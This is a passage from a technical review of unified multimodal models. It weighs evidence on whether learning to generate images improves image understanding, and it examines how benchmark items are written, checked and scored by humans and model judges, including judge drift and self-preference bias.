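In the table, the "one ability" rows take their understanding scores from the understanding-only copy and their generation scores from the generation-only copy. HPSv3 predicts how much people would like a picture.

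| Design | Training | General questions | Documents and charts | Perception and space | GenEval 2 | DPG-Bench | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | One ability | 67.8 | 72.0 | 60.7 | 51.2 | 79.1 | 7.05 |
| | Both | 68.7 | 72.1 | 61.8 | 51.0 | 78.1 | 5.92 |
| Separate visual branch | One ability | 64.2 | 66.8 | 59.5 | 57.6 | 82.1 | 7.72 |
| | Both | 61.6 | 62.1 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 83.1 | 7.97 |
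| Task split | Both | 69.0 | 72.1 | 62.4 | 64.0 | 82.3 | 7.90 |

The first two designs gave opposite results. With full sharing, joint training slightly improved understanding and made generation worse. The GenEval 2 score hardly changed, although Wu and colleagues call the loss in generation substantial. The clearest drop was in HPSv3, so the pictures mainly became less attractive rather than less faithful to the prompt. With a separate visual branch, joint training raised the GenEval 2 score by 5.9 points and lowered all three understanding scores by 2.1 to 4.7 points.

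Wu and colleagues suggest that when understanding and generation share parameters, one objective tends to dominate them. A pretrained language model already represents meaning, which favours understanding, whereas a new branch has no such bias and generation comes to dominate it. The training mix may also have contributed, since it contained more than twice as many generation examples as understanding examples.

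Even the ability that fared worse seems to have helped the models represent images. The researchers froze the fully shared copies and trained simple classifiers on their internal representations of images. The classifiers recognised objects, outlined regions and estimated depth better with the joint copy's representations. In the design with a separate visual branch, joint training brought the representations of generated images closer to those of their captions.

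The task split avoided both losses. Wu and colleagues didn't train single-ability copies with this design, so the closest comparisons are with copies that used their other designs. The task-split model beat the fully shared, understanding-only copy by 1.2, 0.1 and 1.7 points on the three groups of understanding tests. That copy processes text and images exactly as the task-split model would without its generation branch. For generating images from text, the closest match is the generation-only copy with a separate visual branch, which the task-split model beat by 6.4 points on GenEval 2 and 0.3 on DPG-Bench.

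These training gains in both directions are promising, but they may not come entirely from learning the other ability. Unlike the other copies, the task-split model was also trained to reconstruct partly hidden images. Wu and colleagues report no repeat runs, so differences of about a point may be noise.

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generation as Auxiliary Supervision Enhancing Visual Understanding at Zero Inference Overhead*, also found that a separate branch keeps generation training from lowering understanding scores. Their generation branch predicts an internal representation of a target image instead of its pixels. They remove the branch after training, so the final model can't generate images. Adding this objective lowered the average understanding score from 47.25 to 46.00 when the network was fully shared, but raised it to 48.25 when the branch split off halfway through the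 network.

Full sharing therefore hurt understanding in Guo and colleagues' experiment but slightly helped it in Wu and colleagues'. One possible reason is that Guo and colleagues used a frozen, pretrained image encoder. Wu and colleagues' models learned to process images from scratch, so training on generation could improve their understanding more.

In *Transferability Between Understanding and Generation in Unified Multimodal Models*, Kang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained models in a skill such as counting through either understanding or generation, then tested it through the other. The skill carried over consistently in models with a fully shared network and a single image encoder, but hardly at all in loosely coupled ones.

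This finding is compatible with the losses described above, because shared parameters can transfer a skill between understanding and generation and also make the two objectives compete. Training a model to draw the right number of objects can lower the quality of its pictures, so Kang and colleagues train it to answer counting questions instead and rely on the skill transferring to drawing.

### Drawing diagrams or describing them

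Researchers can test whether a gain comes from learning to draw or just from the extra pictures by training one model to draw the pictures and another to describe them. Wu and colleagues did this with geometry. They trained one model on 965,000 geometry and mathematics problems and general data. A second model also learned to draw and edit geometric diagrams. A third was given the same diagrams as the second but learned to describe each diagram or edit in words.

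| Training | Geometry3K | PGPS9K | MathVerse | MathVista | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems only | 59.90 | 72.40 | 60.13 | 71.80 | 66.06 |
| Problems and describing diagrams | 63.56 | 73.90 | 59.11 | 73.60 | 67.54 |
| Problems and drawing diagrams | 65.39 | 73.40 | 63.15 | 74.30 | 69.06 |

Compared with training only on problems, learning to draw the diagrams raised the average score by 3.0 points. Learning to describe the same diagrams (the middle row) raised it by 1.5 points, so about half of the gain doesn't require drawing. On Geometry3K, descriptions account for two thirds of the gain, and on PGPS9K they did better than drawing. Drawing has its largest advantage over descriptions on MathVerse, where the model trained on descriptions scored lower than the model trained only on problems.

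This comparison substantially weakens the objection that joint training helps only by adding data. However, the result is small and comes from one set of runs. On Geometry3K, drawing beat description by 11 of the 601 test problems.

The result may also depend on how detailed the descriptions are. A caption might mention a triangle inside a circle without giving the positions of the corners, which a drawing has to include. If the benefit comes from having to specify every detail, a model might gain as much from writing out the coordinates of every point and line. Coordinates would therefore be a stricter control than an ordinary description.

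Wu and colleagues also studied vector graphics, which store a picture as code. They used 359,000 icons and trained models to write an icon's code, draw an icon from its code, or do both. Joint training raised the score for writing code from 80.64 to 81.70 and the score for drawing from 80.21 to 86.52. The joint model was also better at answering questions about an icon's appearance from the code alone.

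In a third study, the models learned to answer questions about three-dimensional scenes and to generate images of them, for example by filling in a missing frame as a camera moves through a room. Joint training improved scores on eight of nine understanding benchmarks and raised the average from 57.15 to 59.01. It also improved all five measures of the generated images.

Wu and colleagues conclude from these cases that understanding and generation reinforce each other when the tasks rely on the same knowledge. That is plausible, but they ran the description control only for geometry. In the other two studies, the gains may come partly from additional icons and scenes. Testing the role of shared knowledge would also require a pair of tasks with little in common.

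Guo and colleagues separated the effect of the data from the effect of the objective in another way. They added the generation examples to ordinary training but did not train the model to predict the images.

| Training | Average understanding score |
|---|---|
| Understanding data only | 47.25 |
| With 11% more understanding data | 47.73 |
| With the generation examples, but no image prediction | 47.14 |
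| With a generation branch, but no image prediction | 47.63 |
| With a generation branch and image prediction | 48.25 |

Merely including the examples didn't help, so image prediction seems to matter. But training on 11% more understanding data gave about half the gain. Despite the higher average, the full method scored lower on counting and spatial questions than understanding data alone, 75.15 compared with 76.92.

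Guo and colleagues repeated some of the runs. Three runs of the full method averaged 48.46 (standard deviation 0.37), 0.73 points above the model trained on 11% more understanding data. With eight times as much data, the advantage over a similarly extended baseline shrank to 0.19 points, well within the variation between runs. Earlier experiments that Qiu and colleagues cite show a similar decline as understanding data increases.

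*CoRe* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of extra data by training two versions of a small model from scratch on the same 12 million captioned images. The first learned only to match images with captions, while the second also learned to generate images from captions and captions from images. In a standard classification test, the second version recognised 50.63% of the images, compared with 49.51% for the first.

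The joint version used no additional images, so extra image data can't explain this gain of 1.1 points. It did have additional parts for generation during training, which required more computation. Understanding here mainly means recognising and matching images, so the result may not carry over to a model that has to answer complex questions in words.

### Drawing first, then answering

The order of training may matter too. In *OmniTaskonomy*, Ge, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained BAGEL further on pairs of tasks with the same input but different outputs. One pair uses a jigsaw with four shuffled pieces. BAGEL produces the restored picture in the drawing version and writes down the order of the pieces in the answering version. In the other, Zoom-In, BAGEL orders four views of a picture from least to most magnified.

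Ge and colleagues compared six training procedures and tested only the written answers. Every procedure used the same 1,000 answering examples, while the number of drawing examples varied up to 100,000.

| Training procedure | Effect of adding drawing examples |
|---|---|
| Answering only | None used |
| Drawing, then answering | Steady gains |
| Drawing, then both mixed together | Steady gains |
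| Both mixed together | Weaker or less stable gains |
| Both mixed together, then answering | Weaker or less stable gains |
| Drawing with the shared parameters frozen, then both mixed together | Weaker or less stable gains |

The last procedure serves as a control. Its first stage trained BAGEL to draw but updated only the parameters used for generation. The weaker results suggest that training on drawing helps by changing parameters that BAGEL also uses to answer questions.

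Drawing examples could also replace some of the answering examples. On Zoom-In, 100,000 drawing examples followed by 1,000 answering examples worked about as well as 10,000 answering examples alone. On the jigsaw, matching 10,000 answering examples took 100,000 drawing examples and 3,000 answering examples.

This is a poor exchange for puzzles, because the program that shuffles the pieces can also supply the answers. It could be more useful where target images are easier to collect than written answers. A depth camera, for example, can record millions of depth maps without anyone writing a question.

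An experiment in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* suggests why drawing first might work. The researchers trained models on computer-generated scenes of simple objects, removing one concept, such as the colour yellow, from all questions and captions but keeping it in the drawing examples. The resulting model answered questions about yellow objects no better than a model that had never encountered yellow.

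The researchers then put yellow back into the training data for both models. The model that had drawn yellow objects was quicker to learn to answer questions about them. Across the colours and shapes tested, the model that had drawn them had an average accuracy 13 to 27 points higher during this stage. Drawing had apparently taught the model something it could use to answer questions only after some practice at answering them. This fits the concept-teaching experiments, in which models that had learned to draw a new object could rarely name it.

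The same experiment found more immediate transfer from understanding to generation than the reverse. Models whose training data included a spatial relation, a size or a number only in questions and captions drew it better than models whose training data never included it. From generation to understanding, only counting transferred immediately, and only slightly.

However, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* also reports that training all the abilities together from an early stage works better than training them one after another. Those models were still acquiring their basic abilities, whereas BAGEL had already acquired them. Ge and colleagues' mixed batches also contained up to 212 drawing examples for every 64 answering examples, so the drawing examples may have overwhelmed the effect of the answering ones.

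After drawing-first training, BAGEL wrote the correct order for 88.2% of the jigsaws it could also draw correctly, and for 64.3% of those it could not. As in the agreement benchmarks, some of this link may exist because certain puzzles are easier both to draw and to write out.

### Which drawings help which answers

Solving a jigsaw by drawing and solving it in writing are almost the same task. To test how far training on drawing carries over to understanding more broadly, Ge and colleagues compared 19 drawing tasks against 25 understanding capabilities. They took 9,444 questions from seven existing benchmarks and had three AI models sort them by the main capability each question requires. Human reviewers accepted 94.5% of the labels they checked.

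For each drawing task, BAGEL trained on about 50,000 drawing examples and then on 50,000 general questions about images. The baseline trained only on the questions. If s is the drawing task and t is the capability:

transfer from s to t = accuracy on t after drawing practice in s and then questions − accuracy on t after questions only

This is a training gain for understanding, averaged over three runs. The table shows some of the statistically significant results.

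| Drawing task | Capability | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a missing rectangle | 2D ordering (restoring the order of shuffled pieces) | +7.2 |
| Solve a jigsaw | 2D ordering | +6.8 |
| Show each point's distance from the camera | Real-world distances and sizes | +3.8 |
| Show the direction each surface faces | Real-world distances and sizes | +3.4 |
| Draw a box around a described object | Counting | +2.5 |
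| Mark every object of a given type | Counting | +2.0 |
| Divide the picture into regions using surface shape | Recognising categories | +1.2 |

Many of these connections make sense, since a model that can find and mark individual objects should be better at counting them, and one that can draw depth should be better at judging distances. But the training task doesn't always need to closely match the skill being tested. Filling in a rectangle improved 2D ordering slightly more than solving jigsaws did, although the 190 questions are too few to establish which works better.

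Experiments by Guo and colleagues support the same conclusion. Training on segmentation raised the model's combined score for counting and spatial questions by 2.0 points, and training on locating objects raised it by 2.4. In ordinary text-to-image training, short, generic captions raised the average understanding score by 0.24 points, while prompts that specified several objects and how they relate raised it by 0.71. These are differences between single runs, but they support the idea that the content of image-generation training matters as much as the amount.

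Of the 19 capabilities with more than 100 questions, only five improved significantly after any of the drawing tasks. No drawing task significantly improved reading text or judging appearance. For the seven capabilities with the most questions, gains and losses nearly cancelled out, for an average change of 0.13 points. Scores for matching points between pictures fell by an average of 2.25.

A benchmark that combines all these capabilities could therefore show almost no effect, even if learning to draw substantially improved some of them. The measured effect would also depend on how many questions test each capability.

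The individual gains are less certain because the baseline skipped the drawing stage and so had only about half as many training updates. All the drawing tasks had nearly equal training, so the extra training can't explain why one task helped more than another. But it could explain part of a gain that appears after many different tasks, such as the improvement in counting, which followed 12 of the 19 tasks. Ge and colleagues could test this by giving the baseline a first stage of equal length in which it describes the target images in words, as Wu and colleagues did for geometry.

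Some of the significant results could also be due to chance. The main results cover 361 combinations of drawing task and capability, and Ge and colleagues count a result as significant if chance would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. They don't describe any correction for testing so many combinations. Without one, chance alone would produce about 18 significant results, roughly nine of them gains.

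The study reports at least 37 significant gains, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. A single small gain, such as the 1.2 points for recognising categories, could more easily be due to chance.

All the results for one capability also depend on the same baseline. If the baseline runs happened to do badly at counting, all 19 drawing tasks would appear to help with counting. Averaging three runs reduces this risk, but the significance test doesn't account for it because the test includes only variation between questions, not between training runs.

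### Predicting which tasks will help

Predicting these gains would take less compute than training a model for every drawing task. Ge and colleagues tried to predict them from gradients, which show how training on an example would change each parameter. If drawing and answering require similar changes, training on one might improve the other, but if the changes are opposite, it might undo progress.

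The researchers measured this alignment in the original BAGEL, before any further training, using a small group of parameters that had shown the strongest alignment on the jigsaw and Zoom-In tasks. Across 133 combinations of drawing task and capability, alignment and transfer had a correlation of 0.529. Alignment therefore accounts for about 28% of the variation in transfer, so it can help choose promising tasks but can't replace the experiment.

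The 133 combinations involve only seven capabilities, so they aren't 133 independent pieces of evidence. When the researchers averaged the results for each capability, the correlation was 0.795. Much of that correlation comes from matching points between pictures, which has both the lowest alignment and the largest loss. Without that capability, the correlation falls to about 0.39.

### Why the studies disagree

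*UMM-JEPA* (2026) summarizes the controlled studies as showing that learning to understand images helps generation, but learning to generate them doesn't consistently help understanding. An earlier study, *Are Unified Vision-Language Models Necessary* (2025), found benefits in both directions across several architectures, and these benefits increased with the amount of data.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* provides the clearest evidence for an asymmetry. The researchers kept the amount of training in one ability fixed and added up to four times as much training in the other. Adding understanding data markedly improved generation, while adding generation data changed understanding scores only slightly, with no clear trend. Both comparisons added data as well as a second objective, so extra data alone can't easily explain why only generation clearly improved.

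This seems to contradict the gains in understanding that Wu and colleagues found, but part of the disagreement may be about size. With full sharing and general data, those gains were about one point or less, which another researcher might reasonably call a fluctuation.

The larger gains mostly come from experiments where the generation and understanding tasks are related. Wu and colleagues paired geometry problems with geometric diagrams, and Ge and colleagues found their largest gain where the drawing task and the questions both involved reconstructing a picture. General image generation includes a lot of practice, such as drawing convincing fur, that has little to do with most questions. *Generation Enhances Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models via Multi-Representation Generation* (Su, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also uses more targeted practice. According to Guo and colleagues, its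 method trains a model to generate depth maps and segmentation maps as well as ordinary images.

The effect of generation training on understanding may also depend on how the generated image is represented. Guo and colleagues report that the large-scale study UniHetero found that predicting an image's meaningful features can improve understanding, while training on pixels can harm it. In their own experiments, the average understanding score fell by 1.65 points when they let generation training change the pretrained image encoder, which suggests one way this harm could arise.

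But Wu and colleagues' models improved at understanding even though they generated pixels, perhaps because they had no pretrained encoder to damage. The lack of an encoder can't fully explain their gains, though, since *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports the same asymmetry for models that work directly with pixels.

Training order is another possible explanation. Many joint experiments mix understanding and generation data from the start, and in Ge and colleagues' comparison this gave weaker or less stable gains than training on image generation first. No study has yet varied architecture, training order and task overlap in one experiment, so their relative importance remains uncertain.

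### One model or a planner and an executor

All the comparisons so far concern training gains. Wu and colleagues also measured a system gain, using editing requests that require some reasoning. For example, a request might be to show how a bowl of fruit will look in two weeks. The model has to predict what will change before it can edit the picture.

The experiment trained three new models from the same task-split model, using the same set of examples. The first reads the picture and the request, reasons about the change, writes an explicit instruction, and generates the new picture. The other two form a pipeline in which a planner reasons about the request and writes the instruction, then an executor generates the new picture from the original picture, the request and the instruction.

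| Test | One model | Planner and executor | System gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISEBench | 18.88 | 16.66 | +2.22 |
| KRIS-Bench | 68.33 | 66.48 | +1.85 |

This comparison is much fairer than RealUnify's, which used models from different companies. The pipeline even has a size advantage, because it can use a whole model for each half of the job.

The single model's lead is small, though. It completed 68 of RISEBench's 360 tasks, and the pipeline completed 60. The single model did better on changes over time, cause and effect, and spatial changes, but worse on logical puzzles, where it completed 8 tasks to the pipeline's 10. On KRIS-Bench, it led in all three categories.

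Some of the lead may come from information lost between the two models, since the executor receives the planner's final instruction but not its reasoning. Giving the executor the full reasoning would show how much of the lead this loss explains.

The comparison also doesn't show whether learning both abilities improved the single model, because the planner and executor came from a model that had already learned both. To measure any benefit, the pipeline would need a planner that never learned to generate images and an executor that never learned to answer questions about them.

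## Human labels and model judges

The system gain that Wu and colleagues measured on RISEBench amounts to eight edited pictures, so a few different judgments would have erased it. Every picture's score depends on such judgments, and in recent benchmarks a model usually makes them.

Making and running a benchmark involves writing the items, checking them, and scoring the models' outputs. People, models, or programs can do each job, and most benchmarks use a mix of the three.

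| Benchmark | Writing items | Checking items | Scoring outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealUnify | Ten people write the drawing prompts; people, scripts and older datasets supply the questions about pictures | Three reviewers, who must all agree | Gemini 2.5 Pro for pictures, an answer key for answers |
| Unison | Mostly models and scripts | Automatic filters, then ten people | Mainly a judge trained for the benchmark |
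| UEval | GPT-5 and people write questions; Gemini 2.5 Pro drafts marking criteria | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Uni-MMMU | Programs, a language model and older datasets | Programs and people | Programs where possible, mostly open models elsewhere |
| OmniTaskonomy | Older benchmarks supply the questions; three models sort them | Four people, on a sample | Answer keys |

### Writing and checking the items

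Ten undergraduates and doctoral students specialising in AI wrote RealUnify's drawing prompts and the questions for scoring each picture. According to Shi and colleagues, three reviewers checked that each item was correct and objective and had only one right answer.

Requiring all three reviewers to agree should catch most careless mistakes, but it works less well for problems that all of them are prone to miss. The ambiguous prompt about birds leaving a tree passed all three, perhaps because a reviewer who knows the intended answer tends to read the prompt in the way that fits it.

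For *Unison*, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro drafted captions and prompts, Qwen-Image generated images from text, and a large Qwen3-VL model wrote questions and answer options. Ten people then spent three weeks verifying and correcting the results. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were also tested on the finished benchmark and came first and second. Prompts in a model's own style may be easier for it to follow. Any such advantage is probably too small to explain their lead of more than 16 points over BAGEL, but it could decide a closer contest such as UEval, where GPT-5 wrote many of the questions and GPT-5-Thinking leads by 0.4 points.

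A Gemini, a GPT and a Claude model each sorted OmniTaskonomy's questions by capability. Ge and colleagues kept a question if at least two of the models agreed. All three agreed on 93.3% of the questions kept.

Four people then gave 400 verdicts on 250 of these questions. They accepted the models' label 378 times, chose a different one 10 times, and were unsure 12 times. They therefore agreed with the models in 97.4% of definite verdicts and 94.5% of all verdicts. Both figures probably overstate the models' accuracy, because the reviewers saw the proposed label before deciding and may have accepted a reasonable label when they would otherwise have chosen another. The reviewers also agreed closely with each other, but they had all seen the same suggestion. Asking them to label the questions without seeing the models' choice would be a stricter test.

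Wrong category labels matter less here than wrong scores would. If a question about distance is labelled as counting, it has that label for both the model trained on drawing and the baseline. The error makes it harder to tell which capability improved, but it doesn't favour either model.

### Questions, rubrics and programs

The yes/no questions in RealUnify are narrow. For the prompt about oranges in baskets, one question might be whether the picture shows oranges, and another whether there are exactly six. With such questions, the judge can rely less on a general impression, although it can still miscount.

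A rubric, such as UEval's list of marking criteria for each question, works similarly but can also cover text and the quality of a whole response. In a published example about the Statue of Liberty, one criterion requires the picture to show people behind the crown's windows, and another requires the text to explain the spiral staircase. The response met the text criterion but failed the picture criterion.

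Li and colleagues checked Gemini 2.5 Pro's marking of 10% of GPT-5-Thinking's responses, and people agreed with it on about 90% of the criteria. They also had six judges mark GPT-5-Thinking's responses with the same rubrics. The averages below cover all eight task types.

| Judge | Landmarks | Technology guides | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 84.3 | 74.3 | 73 |
| Seed1.6-Vision | 85.5 | 67.8 | 72 |
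| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 82.0 | 57.7 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0 | 57.0 | 66 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 81.8 | 53.6 | 62 |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 80.0 | 45.4 | 57 |

The judges nearly agree on landmarks, where the criteria mention specific details. Their scores differ by up to 29 points on technology guides, where the criteria cover things such as whether the steps progress logically. Li and colleagues recommend Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-Thinking and Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking as judges because their scores are similar. But GPT-5-Thinking's average score is 9 points below Gemini's, while the average for the Qwen model they don't recommend is only 2 points above Gemini's.

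A benchmark doesn't need a judge when a program can compute the correct picture. Zou and colleagues generated mazes with a single route and used a search algorithm to find it, so they know what each maze should look like after every move. Their program always gives the same result for the same drawing, but it can reject one that a person would accept, for example because the colours are slightly off.

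Most of Uni-MMMU's other tasks need a judge. In geometry, an open vision-language model compares the drawn helper lines with a correct diagram. Zou and colleagues tested their judges on 150 outputs from the geometry, science and code tasks, and report the agreement with people as Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

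The kappa between the judge and the people was 0.717 for pictures and 0.740 for text. If the judge and the people each passed half of the pictures, chance agreement would be 50%, and a kappa of 0.717 would mean they agreed on about 86% of the pictures.

Scoring can also combine a model judge with a program. To score BAGEL's jigsaws, Ge and colleagues had a Gemini model report which piece was in each position. A program then passed the drawing only if all four positions matched, every piece appeared once, and the judge's ratings were high enough. The program rejects a jigsaw if the reported arrangement is wrong, even if the judge rates it highly, but it can't correct the report when the judge misreads a piece.

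Specialised tools can also replace model judges on tasks where those judges are known to be weak. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes how the developers of the image model LongCat-Image used text-recognition software to check rare Chinese characters, which general vision-language models often misread. The survey recommends simple measures for coarse filtering, model judges for meaning, and people for calibration.

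### What a judge's mistakes do to a gain

A judge that is equally generous to both sets of pictures in a comparison doesn't distort the gain:

measured gain = true gain + (judge's error in the second score − judge's error in the first)

Shi and colleagues had four experts score pictures from several models, then compared the experts' average with the scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL.

| Model | Scored by | Direct | In steps | Gain |
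|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | People | 31.5 | 44.2 | +12.7 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.7 | 47.7 | +15.0 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 35.3 | 59.0 | +23.7 |
| OneCAT | People | 36.0 | 38.8 | +2.8 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.5 | 39.0 | +1.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 35.5 | 44.7 | +9.2 |
| OmniGen2 | People | 27.7 | 30.3 | +2.6 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3 | 32.5 | +2.2 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 33.5 | 38.8 | +5.3 |

If the experts' scores are correct, Qwen2.5-VL scored BAGEL's direct pictures 3.8 points too high and its stepwise pictures 14.8 points too high. This 11-point difference is almost half of the gain Qwen2.5-VL measured from direct to stepwise pictures. Gemini's scores were 1.2 and 3.5 points too high, which added 2.3 points to the gain.

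A model judge can score one set of pictures accurately and still misjudge the gain. Qwen2.5-VL's score for OneCAT's direct pictures was within half a point of the experts' score, but its estimate of OneCAT's gain was more than three times theirs. Gemini scored OmniGen2 over two points too high both times, so the errors nearly cancelled out when the gain was calculated.

Errors don't cancel merely because the judge applies the same standards throughout. Suppose that a share p of the pictures is correct, and that the judge passes a share h of the correct pictures and a share f of the wrong ones. Then:

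measured score = h × p + f × (1 − p)

measured gain = (h − f) × true gain

A judge that passes 90% of correct pictures and 20% of wrong ones would turn BAGEL's gain of 12.7 points into 8.9. The measured gain is the true gain multiplied by the difference between those two rates, which can't be more than 1, so a judge with the same error rates in both conditions can't enlarge a gain. Qwen2.5-VL, used as the judge, nearly doubled BAGEL's gain, so its error rates must have differed between the two sets of pictures. One possible reason is that a picture drawn from a plainly worded prompt shows the right objects more clearly, and the judge then passes it despite a wrong number or colour.

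A judge's overall rate of agreement with people doesn't show whether it makes the same errors on pictures produced with and without an intermediate step. A judge that agrees with people on 90% of pictures could, in the worst case, wrongly fail 10% of the direct pictures and wrongly pass 10% of the stepwise ones, which would create a 20-point gain where there was no real difference. UEval's check covers one model's ordinary responses, and Uni-MMMU's pools outputs from several tasks, so neither compares the judge's errors between the two conditions.

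BAGEL's gain in RealUnify is large under every judge. Most of the other models gain so little that changing the judge shifts their scores by about as much.

### A judge trained for one benchmark

*Unison* trains its own judge, Unison-Judge, instead of relying on a general model. The judge is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, trained on 8,000 human-labelled samples, 2,000 for each of the benchmark's four dimensions. The paper then compares the judgments of Unison-Judge and three other models with human judgments on 231 samples.

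| Agreement with people | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Unison-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | 0.885 | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.896 |
| Understanding-guided generation | 0.863 | 0.870 | 0.887 | 0.893 |
| Generation-guided understanding | 0.524 | 0.824 | 0.831 | 0.863 |
| Mutual enhancement | 0.806 | 0.891 | 0.911 | 0.895 |
| Average | 0.770 | 0.869 | 0.884 | 0.887 |

Most of the improvement over Qwen3-VL-8B comes from generation-guided understanding, which includes the puzzles about folding a flat pattern into a cube. The untrained model agreed with people only about half the time on this dimension. If the 231 samples are split evenly, each dimension has about 58. If the figures are shares of matching verdicts, training corrected about 20 of those 58, which is too many to be luck.

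Unison-Judge has the best reported average agreement with people, but its lead over Gemini 3 Pro is 0.003, or less than one sample out of 231. Gemini agreed with people more often on two of the four dimensions. The practical advantage of Unison-Judge is that it is small and public, so anyone can run the same version.

The judge's agreement with human labels may not hold for new models and tasks. The 231 samples come from the same benchmark tasks the judge trained on. It may have learned what a badly folded cube looks like in current models' drawings, but a future model might make subtler mistakes or draw correct cubes in an unfamiliar style. A more informative test would leave all of one model's pictures out of the training data and measure agreement on those pictures alone, then do the same with one type of task.

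*GenArena* (2026), a study of how to evaluate generated images, notes that trained judges of this kind need large, costly collections of human preferences and regular updates as image models change. It also finds that judges that score each picture separately tend to be inconsistent, even with themselves.

### Judges that fall behind the pictures

GenEval shows that a model judge can become outdated. Its object detector and CLIP agreed well with people in 2023. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with eight image models released over three years. Three people judged each picture, giving 23,226 judgements.

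The table shows six of the models. The last two columns give the change in score when the models drew from more detailed versions of the prompts, which the researchers didn't use with the two oldest models.

| Model | GenEval | People | Gain from rewriting, GenEval | Gain from rewriting, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | – | – |
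| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | +16.7 | +22.2 |
| BAGEL (with reasoning) | 78.8 | 87.7 | +7.3 | +7.4 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | +5.8 | +2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | +6.7 | +3.6 |

GenEval scores were within about 3 points of human ratings for the two oldest models but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. Gemini scored lower than BAGEL on GenEval but 5 points higher in human ratings.

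The detector was trained on everyday photographs, which usually show dining tables from above with chairs or people around them. It missed the dining table in an image generated by BAGEL, apparently because it misclassified the table as a bench. As image models' outputs became less like its training photographs, the detector missed more correctly generated objects.

GenEval can underrate a model and still measure its gain from prompt rewriting accurately, as long as the error is about the same for original and rewritten prompts. It underrated BAGEL by about 9 points with both, so the measured gain was almost exactly right. For Qwen-Image, the error shrank from 11.0 points with the original prompts to 7.6 with the rewritten ones, so GenEval showed more than twice the gain that people saw.

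A later check also suggests that GenEval marks some correct images wrong. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for improving generated images, used GPT-5.5 to recheck 227 of its images that GenEval had marked wrong, and GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct. This isn't a full estimate of GenEval's error, because GPT-5.5 can make mistakes too and didn't recheck the images that GenEval had passed.

GenEval 2 replaces GenEval's prompts and scoring. Each of its 800 prompts contains three to ten "atoms" (objects, numbers, attributes and relations). One of the longest asks for seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants. Half of the 40 objects are not on the original detector's list. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, replaces the detector and answers one question about each atom.

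Soft-TIFA uses the probability that the judge model assigns to the expected answer, so an uncertain "yes" counts for less than a confident one. If the probabilities for three atoms are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10, their ordinary average is 0.67, which estimates how much of the prompt the picture gets right. Their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 0.45. It falls sharply if any atom is missing, so it is closer to a measure of whether the whole picture is correct.

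Kamath and colleagues report that a correct picture gets a higher geometric mean than an incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for an older method that asks the same model a single question about the whole prompt. But ranking pictures correctly doesn't guarantee accurate scores. People judged 31.0% of Gemini's pictures and 16.0% of BAGEL's entirely correct, while the average geometric means were 44.6 and 23.1. Gemini's lead was 15.0 points in the human judgments and 21.5 in the geometric means, partly because the geometric mean gives some credit to pictures that aren't fully correct.

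The new judge may also become less reliable over time. When Kamath and colleagues used the single-question method with three generations of Qwen vision-language models, each generation's judgements matched human ones well for image models older than itself and less well for newer ones. The drop was smaller with one question per atom, but they acknowledge that it could still grow, and recommend regular audits against human judgement. They also recommend open models as judges, because a company can change or withdraw a model such as GPT-4o, making old scores impossible to reproduce.

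### Do judges favour their own family?

Many benchmarks use a Gemini or GPT model to judge other Gemini and GPT models. High scores for models from the judge's own family don't by themselves show bias, since those models' outputs may be better.

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026), twelve vision-language models each captioned 4,500 photographs and then scored all 54,000 captions. The researchers adjusted for how generous each judge was overall and how highly all the judges rated each model's captions, but every model still favoured its own. Some also favoured captions from related models. LLaVA-1.5, for example, preferred those from other models in the LLaVA family.

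A likely reason model judges favor their own output is that models write text to which they assign high probability, and they tend to score such text higher when judging. The results are relative, so they show how much a judge's bias differs from that of other judges, but not how many points it adds to a score. Combining several judges reduced the bias without reducing agreement with people.

Research on text-only tasks suggests that self-preference is weaker in recent models. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 both to write responses and to judge them. After adjusting for differences in judge strictness and response quality, it found that judges were modestly more lenient toward responses from their own model family. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured self-preference against independent reference judgements and found that models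 trained to reason at length were not necessarily less biased than ordinary ones.

These studies concern text, and the explanation may not apply to images. Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't generate Nano Banana's images, so it wouldn't necessarily assign them a higher probability than other models' images. The risk of self-preference is clearer when a unified model scores its own images, as in UniEval, or when a judge scores written answers from its own model family, as in UEval.

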